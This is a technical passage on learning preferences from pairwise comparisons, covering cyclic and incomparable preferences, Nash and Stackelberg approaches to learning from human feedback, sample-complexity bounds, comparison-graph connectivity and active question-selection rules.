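The last example has a consistent ranking, even though a logistic model can't represent it. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three levels of consistency. Suppose people choose A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. The moderate version requires the rate for A over C to be at least the lower of the other two, and the strong version requires it to be at least the higher. The example's rates of 60%, 90% and 60% satisfy the weak and moderate versions but not the strong one. Thurstone's model can't fit them either, because every model that applies one increasing function to utility differences satisfies the strong version.

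A cycle violates even the weak version. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of the people rank three options A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A.

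If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, the best logistic fit gives every option the same score. It predicts an even split on each pair, although people actually divide two to one. The result is worse if the learner never asks people to compare A with C. A logistic model then fits the remaining answers perfectly, with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. This implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, so the model predicts that 80% of people would choose A, when only 33% would. The option ranked first depends on which pair the learner leaves out. A comes first in this case, but B would if the learner left out A and B, and C would if it left out B and C.

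Okahara and colleagues keep this information by splitting each pair's log odds into a score difference and a cyclic part. With three options, the learner adds the log odds around the loop and assigns a third of the total to each pair as its cyclic part. In the Condorcet example, the cyclic parts account for all of the log odds, and the score differences are zero. Their full model also estimates how certain each part is, and uses measured properties of the pairs to explain some of the cycles. They applied it to records of dominance contests between animals.

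Cycles also appear in comparisons of language models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two models, and finds a cyclic component larger than sampling error would produce. The paper attributes this to uneven attention, but voters with different preferences could produce the same pattern.

People can disagree even when their answers contain no cycles. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People then split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each person answers only one question, the learner can't tell these populations apart, although everyone in the first puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language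 models, reports a general proof that comparisons from mixed groups can't identify the types of people in them. The learner would need rankings of three or more options.

### Learning preferences without a score

One response is to replace scores with a preference model, which takes both options as input and directly predicts which one people will choose, so it can represent a cycle. But when every option loses to some other option, the learner needs a new definition of the best choice.

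Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game in which two players choose answers at the same time, and each wins if people prefer its answer. The solution is a random mixture of answers that people prefer at least half the time, on average, to any alternative. In the Condorcet example with equal groups, each option gets a probability of one third. The solution doesn't depend on which pairs the learner sampled, as long as the preference model is accurate, but a user may not want an assistant that answers at random.

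Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn. The leader gives an answer, and the follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader therefore looks for the answer whose lowest win rate against any other answer is highest. Suppose the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population. A's lowest win rate is 40%, against C. B's is 35%, against A, and C's is 25%, against B. So the leader picks A, and the follower replies with C. The Nash solution for the same population is to choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

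The follower is useful because users' combined preferences may form a cycle even though each user has a clear favourite. With equal-sized groups of users, two random draws from the Nash mixture include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The leader's answer and one reply from the follower include it 67% of the time, and adding a second reply guarantees that it is included.

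In an experiment with a small language model, the follower's answers beat those of a standard reward-based method 66% of the time and those of a Nash method 60% of the time. A preference model, not people, judged these comparisons. Most of the advantage over the Nash method came from having a second attempt, since the leader's answers only tied with that method's. In a larger model, the follower was less accurate than the leader (62% versus 72%) at following instructions that a program could check.

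### Asking about several criteria

Averaging over a random mixture also assumes that a coin toss between two options is never preferred to both of them. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two self-driving policies, one comfortable but slow and the other fast but uncomfortable. An equal mixture of the two is acceptable on both comfort and speed, and a majority prefers it to either policy.

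Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask people to compare policies separately on each criterion. The designer specifies which combinations of results are acceptable. For example, at least 40% of people should prefer the chosen policy on comfort and at least 40% on speed, whichever policy it is compared with. The learner looks for the mixture that comes closest to this target in its least favorable comparison. In their driving study, people preferred the resulting policies overall to those based on a single overall comparison.

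This can recover trade-offs that no fixed weighting of the criteria would produce. But the designer must now choose the criteria and the target, and each person has to answer more questions.

### Letting the agent decline to choose

Sometimes an agent can't rank two options. Learners commonly discard such pairs or record them as ties, but a tie means the agent judges the options equally good. Suppose a driver can't choose between a fast route and a safe one. If the two were equally good, making the fast route one minute faster should make the driver prefer it. If the driver still can't choose, recording both answers as ties would imply that the original fast route and the improved one are equally good, which is false.

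Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The agent has several utilities, one for each objective. In their model, each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With two objectives and utility differences d₁ and d₂, the scores are

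- first option better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- second option better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β.

The constants α and β set how readily the agent gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the agent is to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the driver chooses the first route 88% of the time if it is better by 3 on both speed and safety. If it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, the driver calls the routes incomparable 70% of the time. A logistic model with a single score would treat the second pair as a tie.

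Allowing "incomparable" as an answer makes fitting harder. The answer doesn't show which route is faster and which is safer, so two opposite explanations fit it equally well, and the explanations between them fit worse. Drago and colleagues prove that when there are two or more objectives, no model that behaves as they require can have a convex loss. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but finding it for three is still an open problem.

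Even with unlimited data, the learner can't always recover each objective. If utilities are linear, the number of objectives is known and the pairs are varied enough, it can identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, it can also identify each one, except for their labels and the scale of the conflict between them, which it can't separate from γ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can produce the same answers. A learner could then know exactly how often a driver finds two routes incomparable without knowing how either route scores on speed, safety or comfort.

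## How many comparisons are needed

Suppose the courier never makes mistakes and the learner wants to know the weight on time to within 0.01. To test whether the weight is at least t, the learner can offer a route that saves 1 − t units of time and costs t extra units of money. The utility difference is

(1 − t)w − t(1 − w) = w − t,

so the courier accepts exactly when w is at least t. The learner starts at 0.5 and then keeps testing the middle of the range that remains.

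| Weight tested | Error-free answer | Range left | Chance of this answer from a courier who errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | accept | 0.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.75 | refuse | 0.5 to 0.75 | 62% |
| 0.625 | accept | 0.625 to 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.688 | accept | 0.688 to 0.75 | 53% |
| 0.719 | refuse | 0.688 to 0.719 | 55% |
| 0.703 | refuse | 0.688 to 0.703 | 51% |

After six answers, the middle of the range is 0.695, and the true weight is at most 0.008 away.

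### The limit of one bit per answer

Five answers can't guarantee this accuracy, whichever questions the learner asks. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, so the learner can end up with at most 32 different estimates. Each estimate is within 0.01 of the true weight only if that weight lies in an interval 0.02 wide, so together the estimates cover at most 64% of the range from 0 to 1. Six answers allow 64 estimates, and 50 are enough to cover the whole range. Each further answer at best doubles the number of possible estimates, so ten more answers can improve the accuracy about a thousandfold.

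The same counting argument works for m features. If the weights add up to 1, the learner has m − 1 free weights to find, and the number of estimates needed to cover every possibility to within an error of ε grows like (1/ε)^(m−1). *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prove that any method needs on the order of m log(1/ε) comparisons in the worst case. Letting the agent also answer that two options are exactly equal changes only the constant factor.

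Ge and colleagues give a search that comes close to this limit when the agent makes no errors. The possible weights form a region (a triangle when there are three features), and each answer cuts off part of it. The learner picks an axis and chooses pairs that cut the region roughly in half along it, then moves to the next axis once the region is at most 2ε/√(m−1) wide in that direction. At the end, the true weights lie in a box whose centre is at most ε from any corner. The search takes about m log(√m/ε) answers. With six features and an allowed error of 0.05, it needs about five cuts along each of five axes, or 25 answers. The learner must be able to construct an option with any combination of features, which is easier for hypothetical routes than for essays.

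These small numbers depend on the objective being linear. If the learner knows only that more of each feature is never worse, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the option with the highest combined utility for two agents can take exponentially many comparisons. With 20 features, for example, 184,756 options score equally well on ten features and zero on the other ten. None beats another on every feature, so an agent could value any selection of them, and the learner could not infer anything about the rest from learning about one.

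With a linear objective, by contrast, the learner can find the best of a huge number of options without trying most of them. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) proves that if each option is made up of n yes-or-no choices, about n² error-free comparisons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, whichever combinations are allowed. Thirty such choices can produce over a billion options. A knockout contest among them would need over a billion comparisons, while n² is only 900. However, computing which comparisons to ask for could take exponential time.

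An answer can also carry more than one bit if the agent can choose from more than two replies. In one setting simulated in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a learner that used the extra replies brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while a learner that ignored them still had an error of 0.34 after 100.

### What noise costs

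The last column of the table assumes that the courier's answers follow the logistic model with a consistency factor of 10. The courier will probably answer the first question correctly, but the later answers are close to random because the search quickly narrows to the weights that are hardest to tell apart. The chance of getting all six answers right is about 5%.

One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. When the tested weight is 0.01 from the true one, the utility difference is 0.01 and the courier answers correctly only 52.5% of the time. After n repeats, the observed share of correct answers has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A question this close must be repeated 1,600 times for 52.5% to be two standard errors above one half.

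A learner who knows the noise curve can use the share itself. Take the familiar pair in which one route saves 1 unit of time and costs 2 extra units of money. If the courier accepts with frequency p, the logistic formula gives

w = (2 + (1/10) × ln(p / (1 − p))) / 3.

The standard error of this estimate is 1 / (30 × √(n × p × (1 − p))). At the true acceptance rate of 73%, 57 answers give a standard error of about 0.01.

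The difference between 1,600 and 57 also reflects the confidence required and the size of the pair. The voting example used two standard errors, and the same confidence here would take about 226 answers. The remaining factor of seven comes from the size of the pair, because trading 1 unit of time for 2 of money makes the utility difference change three times as fast with w as trading 0.3 for 0.7 does. Knowing the curve mainly helps because the learner doesn't have to choose pairs that test the true weight exactly. The 1-for-2 trade tests a weight of 2/3, which is only close to 0.7, and the learner can combine answers about many such pairs into one estimate.

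**The bound for repeated questions.** Ge and colleagues' method for noisy answers asks each question in their search T times. If the vote is clear, the learner cuts the region as before. If it is nearly even, the true weights must lie close to the cut, so the learner stops searching along that axis. They state that the total number of answers is on the order of

log(1/δ) / (p₀ − 1/2)².

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and p₀ = F(ε/√(m−1)) is the probability that the agent answers correctly when the true weights are just far enough from the cut to matter.

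The proof doesn't support this total. The formula gives roughly the number of repeats for one question, but the search uses roughly m log(√m/ε) different questions. The proof multiplies the repeats by the number of questions, then omits that factor in its last line. The learner also has to divide the allowed chance of failure among all the questions, which adds some repeats to each. With six features, an allowed error of 0.05, a consistency factor of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the stated formula gives about 3,900 answers if we keep the proof's constant of 4. The calculation in the proof gives about 8,000 repeats for each of 25 questions, or 200,000 answers.

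The paper's explicit rate for the logistic model, √m/ε, is also too small. Near a tie, p₀ − 1/2 is proportional to ε/√m, so its inverse square grows like m/ε². With the missing factor included, the total number of comparisons grows like m²/ε² times logarithms. The main conclusion still holds, since this number is polynomial in m and 1/ε.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods on simulated agents with six random weights. Asking about random pairs did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. Ge and colleagues' search needed about as few questions as the best alternative, Zilberstein and colleagues' own hybrid method. When Zilberstein and colleagues added noise, the search's error grew the most, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller.

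They then used the hybrid to ask 26 people to compare heart transplant policies on six outcomes, such as survival on the waiting list and how far donor hearts travel. Reaching a nominal error of 0.05 took 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. That error is guaranteed only if people answer consistently with a linear utility. On ten further random pairs per person, the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding replies of "too close to call". The researchers also excluded people who gave up, after about eight questions on average, so 40 questions may be more than many people will answer.

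### When the learner cannot choose the pairs

A learner working from existing records can't choose its questions. If the courier makes no errors and the tested weights fall evenly between 0 and 1, the range left after n answers is about 2/n wide on average. Narrowing it to 0.02 takes about 100 answers, compared with six when the learner chooses its questions. Ge and colleagues prove that, to predict new choices with m features, a learner using existing records needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε error-free answers, where ε is now the share of new pairs it may get wrong. Halving the allowed error therefore roughly doubles the number of answers, whereas a learner that chooses its pairs needs only about one more answer per weight.

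When answers are noisy, no fixed number of them is enough for every source of pairs. For example, a source might supply only one pair of routes, with a utility difference of 0.001. The courier would then answer correctly 50.25% of the time, and a reliable majority would take about 160,000 repeats. A closer tie would take even more. This result is less serious than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues count every wrong prediction equally, and picking the worse of these two routes leaves the courier almost as well off. They also show that prediction is still feasible if the pairs are spread out enough that few are near ties.

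Noise can help the learner recover the weights from pairs in which one route is better in every respect. Without noise, these pairs are useless for this purpose. Suppose a route saves 0.2 units of time and 0.1 units of money, and the courier makes logistic errors. The utility difference is 0.1 + 0.1w, or 0.17 when w = 0.7, so the courier accepts about 85% of the time. As Ge and colleagues point out, a learner who knows the noise curve can calculate the weight from this share.

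In this example, though, a standard error of 0.01 would take about 77,000 answers. The result also depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the courier's consistency factor is really 12 and the learner assumes 10, the estimated weight is 1.04, which is impossible, and more answers won't correct the error.

**The error bound for logistic data.** Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general bound for linear objectives with logistic noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ satisfies

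√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C × √((m + log(1/δ)) / n).

Σ is the average of xxᵀ over all the pairs in the data, where x is the vector of feature differences for one pair. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated utility differences for those pairs. Halving this error takes four times as many answers.

The weights can still be inaccurate when the error on the left is small. To bound the error in the weights, the learner must also divide the bound by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the pairs vary in the direction they cover worst. For example, suppose the routes in each pair differ by 1 unit on both time and money, and in 99 pairs out of 100 the same route is better on both. From those 99 pairs, the learner can learn only about the sum of the two weights. It has to use the remaining pair in each hundred to learn how the sum divides between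 them. The eigenvalues of Σ are 1.98 and 0.02. If half the pairs involved a trade-off, both eigenvalues would be 1, and the learner would need about one-fiftieth as many answers for the same guarantee on the weights.

The constant C depends on how large the utilities can be relative to the noise. If this upper limit rises from 1 to 5, the number of answers needed for the same guarantee rises by a factor of about 870. When two options differ greatly in utility, the agent nearly always picks the better one, so the learner sees too few mistakes to estimate the size of the difference accurately.

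This bound also changes the comparison between chosen and unchosen pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that their noisy search needs far fewer answers than passive learning, but they use the rate without the missing factor and write the passive rate as m/ε, although the bound implies m/ε². With logistic noise, well-spread pairs and utilities in a fixed range, the passive guarantee takes about m/ε² answers, while the corrected search takes about m²/ε² times logarithms. Both are upper limits, so passive learning isn't necessarily better in practice. The proven advantage of choosing questions applies to error-free answers and to sources whose pairs are badly spread, but these bounds don't extend it to all noisy data.

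Even a large dataset can lead to a poor decision if it covers some options badly, because an option with little data can get a high estimated reward by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. They suggest lowering each estimate by a margin that reflects its uncertainty. The expected loss then shrinks as the data grows, provided the data covers the best option well enough.

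### Why the comparisons must be connected

When every item has its own score, the comparisons form a graph, with a point for each item and a line between each pair that someone has compared. If the graph has two separate parts, adding 5 to every score in one part changes no prediction about the compared pairs, so the answers can't show how the two groups compare. The learner can avoid this problem by planning questions that connect all the items.

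Being connected is only the minimum. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study pairs that the learner fixes in advance. For d items and n answers, they prove that the total squared error in the scores is at most on the order of

d / (λ₂ × n).

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which is the matrix Σ when each item has its own feature. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them. A low λ₂ means the graph has a bottleneck.

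The best possible error is on the order of d²/n. Comparing every pair equally often achieves it, and so does a star, in which the learner compares one central item with each of the others. A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, has an error of at least d³/n in the worst case. Suppose there are 100 items of nearly equal quality, and the answers are divided equally among the 99 pairs in either design. To compare the two ends of the chain, the learner must add up 99 estimated gaps, each with its own error. To compare two outer items in the star, it needs only two. The chain therefore needs about 50 times as many answers to compare its ends as precisely as the star compares two outer items.

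A design can include many different pairs and still have a bottleneck. Suppose the learner compares all the pairs within each of two groups of 50 items, and just one pair across the groups. Only one of the 2,451 pairs gives information about the gap between the groups. Shah and colleagues show that this design is also worse than the star, even though the star uses only 99 pairs. Their rates assume that utilities stay within a fixed range. If the star's central item were far better than all the others, it would win almost every comparison and the answers would carry little information.

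Comparisons can similarly fail to show how much mistakes matter in one situation relative to another. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, consider a learner choosing between imperfect decision rules, each of which makes mistakes in different situations. Comparisons within one situation can show that misreading a stop sign as a postbox is worse than misreading it as a red light, but not whether misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading a postbox. If the utility can take any form, the learner may therefore keep choosing a bad rule no matter how many such questions it asks. If each question instead covers the combined results of k situations, this source of error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but the questions are harder for people to answer.

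### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend connectivity to any class of objectives, including neural networks. For each pair of candidate objectives, they divide how much the predictions differ on the comparisons in the data by how much the scores differ on the test options. The connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is near zero, two objectives can agree on almost all the data and still disagree badly on the test options. For items with separate scores, connectivity amounts to Shah and colleagues' λ₂, and for linear objectives it is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance.

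They combine it with the margin, which is the difference between the true scores of two options. The learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin. For any threshold k, therefore,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error) / k².

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error in the estimated differences is 0.01. At most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of pairs can have an error above 0.5, so the accuracy is at least 90% − 4% = 86%. Connectivity affects this bound because the mean squared error is at most a term that depends on the model's flexibility and the amount of data, divided by the connectivity.

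In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest margins larger. This improved accuracy substantially when there was little data, but the advantage faded as the data grew. They also varied how good the rejected options were. Very poor and very good rejected options both led to low connectivity and low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

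They then trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset of human or AI preferences. They tested all four models on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, after relabeling those pairs with another reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
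| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins. This fits the theory, because its connectivity to the test pairs was much higher. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having a smaller margin and about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. With only four datasets, the experiment can't separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences between the datasets.

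## Choosing which pair to ask about next

If the courier's first two answers were right, the weight on time lies between 2/3 and 3/4, and the learner can halve that range by testing its midpoint, 0.708. Trading 1 unit of time for m units of money tests a weight of m/(1 + m). So the learner offers a route that saves 1 unit of time and costs about 2.43 units of money.

When the objective has several features or the agent makes mistakes, there is no single midpoint to test, so the learner works in a loop. It keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives, often represented by about a thousand sampled sets of weights. It scores each candidate pair by how useful the answer is likely to be, asks about the highest-scoring pair, updates the distribution and repeats. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so most methods look only one question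 ahead. They differ in how they score a pair. The proofs that choosing pairs helps mostly assume error-free answers, so the case for using these rules with real people rests on experiments.

### Removing volume from the belief

When a Bayesian learner multiplies its belief by the likelihood of an answer, the results add up to less than 1 until the learner rescales them. The missing amount is the volume that the answer removed. Let p be the chance that the agent picks option A, averaged over the whole belief. Answer A then removes a volume of 1 − p, and answer B removes p. The expected volume removed is

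p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p).

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a more cautious version, which maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both versions score pairs with p = 1/2 highest. This makes sense if the agent never errs, because either answer then rules out half of the probability in the belief.

If the agent sometimes errs, p can also be 1/2 because the two options are identical. Every possible weight then gives a 50% chance of each answer. The update halves every probability, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling restores the original belief. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical options always gets the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because search algorithms tend to stop at another pair before finding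 an identical one.

Forbidding identical options doesn't solve the problem, since nearly identical ones score almost as well. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, the robot might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

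### Counting information

Information gain measures how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. For a pair of options it is

H(p) − average of H(p_w),

where p_w is the chance that an agent with weights w picks option A, and the average runs over the belief. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. A good question therefore has a high first term, because the learner can't predict the answer, and a low second term, because the agent would be confident about the answer whatever its weights.

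The table below applies the two rules to the courier. Every pair trades time for money at the same rate, 1 to 2.43, and only the size of the trade varies. For simplicity, the learner treats all weights between 2/3 and 3/4 as equally likely. The true weight is 0.7, so the courier should refuse each trade.

| Time saved | Extra money spent | Chance that the courier refuses | Volume removed | Information gained (bits) |
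|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 51% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 57% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Volume removal scores these pairs equally. Information gain strongly favours the largest trade, which tests the same weight but gives the courier a much clearer choice. In practice, the learner might ask about ten similar deliveries together instead of one.

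Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain and volume removal on people. Fifteen people compared behaviors in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks, and 12 compared the movements of a real Fetch robot (a single arm on a wheeled base). Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Several of the volume-removal questions asked them to choose between two options they couldn't tell apart.

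At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, the researchers showed each person the best behaviour according to each of the two learned objectives. People significantly preferred the behaviour based on the objective learned using information gain. The researchers had asked everyone to rank the features at the start to encourage consistent answers, so other users may be less predictable.

This study didn't give people random questions. The mini-golf study described earlier did, and chosen questions led to clearly better predictions.

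Every question takes up some of the agent's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain and stop asking when even the best pair has a negative score. Their proof that this rule is optimal covers only questions fixed in advance. A learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better by continuing.

Suppose the learner is 99% sure of one set of weights and divides the other 1% equally among 64 alternatives. The agent never errs, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits. No single question has an expected gain of more than about 0.08 bits, so under the rule the learner stops. But it could ask a question that separates the favourite from all the alternatives, at an average loss of 0.02 bits after the penalty. In the 1% of cases where the favourite is wrong, six more questions would gain 1 bit each, or 5.4 bits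 in total after penalties. Averaged over all cases, those later questions add 0.054 bits, which is more than the first question loses.

The same difficulty affects a second theorem in the paper, that choosing the most informative question each time is nearly as good as asking the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper from the same group, acknowledges that nobody knows of such a guarantee for this rule, according to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024).

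### Asking only what affects the decision

A learner that chooses questions by information gain values all reductions in uncertainty equally, even those that won't change what it does. If the courier's menu has one route that saves 3 units of time and another that saves 3 units of money, this learner would keep asking questions even though it already has enough information to recommend a route.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a rule in 2020 that scores questions by regret, the utility lost by acting on the wrong objective. Take two candidate sets of weights, a and b, and let A and B be the best options under each. As Ellis and colleagues set it out, the score is

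P(a) × P(b) × [u_a(A) − u_a(B) + u_b(B) − u_b(A)].

The first difference is the loss if a is correct and the learner acts on b, and the second is the loss if b is correct and the learner acts on a. The learner finds the a and b with the highest score and asks the agent to compare A with B.

On the two-route menu, A and B are the same route for every remaining weight, so the score is zero and the learner can stop. Suppose the menu also has a third route that saves 2 units of time and 2.4 of money. If the weight on time is 2/3, this route is worth 2.13 and the time-saving route is worth 2.00. If the weight is 3/4, they are worth 2.10 and 2.25. The learner should ask the courier to choose between these two routes, which means asking whether 1 unit of time is worth more than 2.4 of money. The losses in the formula are also the differences in utility between the courier's options, so questions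 with more at stake tend to be easier to answer.

To use this rule, the learner must find the best option for any weights. That is easy with three routes but can be very slow for a robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch robot out of their final comparison because computing its best movements would have taken too long. The rule also depends only on the current options, so the learner may know too little if new routes open later.

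Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two objectives behave, for example how closely they agree when ranking a set of test options. The score of a pair is

Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(q).

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief, and P(q) is the overall chance of answer q. The formula gives the expected agreement between two draws from the learner's belief after it hears the answer. If only one route in a hundred has a toll, a learner using information gain would try as hard to learn the weight on tolls as any other weight, whereas a learner using this rule would mostly ignore it, because objectives that differ only on tolls rank nearly all routes the same way.

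The tests used simulated agents that picked the better option about 95% of the time. In one test, the learner asked about options from one source but would later apply the objective to options from another, where 10 of the 15 features had a very different distribution. In a second test, it asked about comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and then judged comments in a philosophy forum. In both tests, learning was faster with the new rule than with information gain.

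However, the designer has to know in advance what the learner will face. If the test options are unrepresentative, the rule will ignore differences that turn out to matter. In the Reddit test, the version designed for one measure of agreement did worse on that measure than a version designed for another. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because the rule looks only one question ahead.

### Asking several questions at once

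Scoring pairs takes a lot of computation. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses 500,000 candidate pairs and 1,000 sampled sets of weights, so each round can require up to 500 million choice probabilities. Designing new pairs can be slower still. When Bıyık and Sadigh designed them one at a time, each took between 79 and 189 seconds, depending on the task, so a person would spend most of the session waiting.

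Choosing ten questions at a time reduced the time per question to 4–6 seconds. Some of the reduction came from using ready-made pairs instead of designing new ones. Batches also let several people with similar preferences answer at the same time.

The disadvantage of asking questions in batches is that the learner can't use the first answer to choose the second question. If it takes the ten pairs with the highest scores, they may all be versions of the same question, such as ten trades at about 1 to 2.43. It also can't check every batch, since 200 candidates can form about 2 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten.

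One quick alternative, called successive elimination, finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten pairs are left. Another sorts the candidates into ten clusters and selects the most central pair in each.

A third method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the score of a batch of two questions is

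q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S²),

where q₁ and q₂ are the information gains of the two questions and S is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two questions that each gain 1 bit but have a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19. If the learner replaces the second with a question that gains only 0.7 bits but has a similarity of 0.1, the score rises to 0.49. For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix, and the learner adds one question at a time.

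Biyik and colleagues compared six ways of building batches of pairs on five simulated robot tasks, with 100 error-free agents in each. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest in the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs was the worst method overall.

Bıyık and Sadigh also tried successive elimination, combined with volume removal, on ten people. Each person answered 150 questions about a simulated car and another 150 about a robot that tosses an object into one of two baskets. About 70 answers were enough for safe, sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing. These figures are rough because the researchers judged them by watching the resulting behaviour, and nobody answered randomly chosen questions for comparison.

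The method detected differences between people. Some aimed for the near basket and others for the far one, and one driver preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

### Constructing a pair

A learner that picks pairs from a pool can only ask about options that already exist. If it constructs its own pairs, it can ask about exactly the trade-off it needs to, but its search for the best pair may fail. Biyik and colleagues found that in two of their five simulated tasks, a learner designing each pair from scratch did worse than one choosing batches from a pool, because its search settled on poor pairs.

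In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) replace most of this search with a formula. They assume that each person has an ideal point, such as a favourite room temperature, and prefers options closer to it. In their view, people give unreliable answers both when two options are almost the same and when they are so far apart that there is little common ground for comparing them.

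Let a and b be the distances from the person's ideal point to options A and B. The chance of choosing A is

P(A over B) = σ((b² − a²) / (s × √(a⁴ + b⁴))),

where σ is the logistic function and s sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows with the distances, so the noise is greater for options that are far from the ideal.

Suppose a person's ideal temperature is 21°C and s = 0.3. Offered 18°C or 22°C, they pick 22°C, the closer one, 95% of the time. They pick the closer temperature only 71% of the time when offered 19.9°C or 20.1°C, and 61% of the time when offered 0°C or 40°C, because both are far from the ideal. Under a logistic model with constant noise, the last choice would be the easiest of the three, because the squared distances from the ideal differ by 80, compared with 8 for the first pair.

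The best question then has a simple form if the belief is roughly a bell curve:

- The midpoint between the two options is the learner's current best guess.
- The line joining them points in the direction in which the learner is most uncertain.
- Each option lies roughly one standard deviation from the midpoint, counting the uncertainty in all directions together. A one-dimensional search finds the exact distance.

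If the learner's best guess is 20°C with a standard deviation of 2, it should offer about 18°C and 22°C. As it becomes more certain, it should bring the two options closer together.

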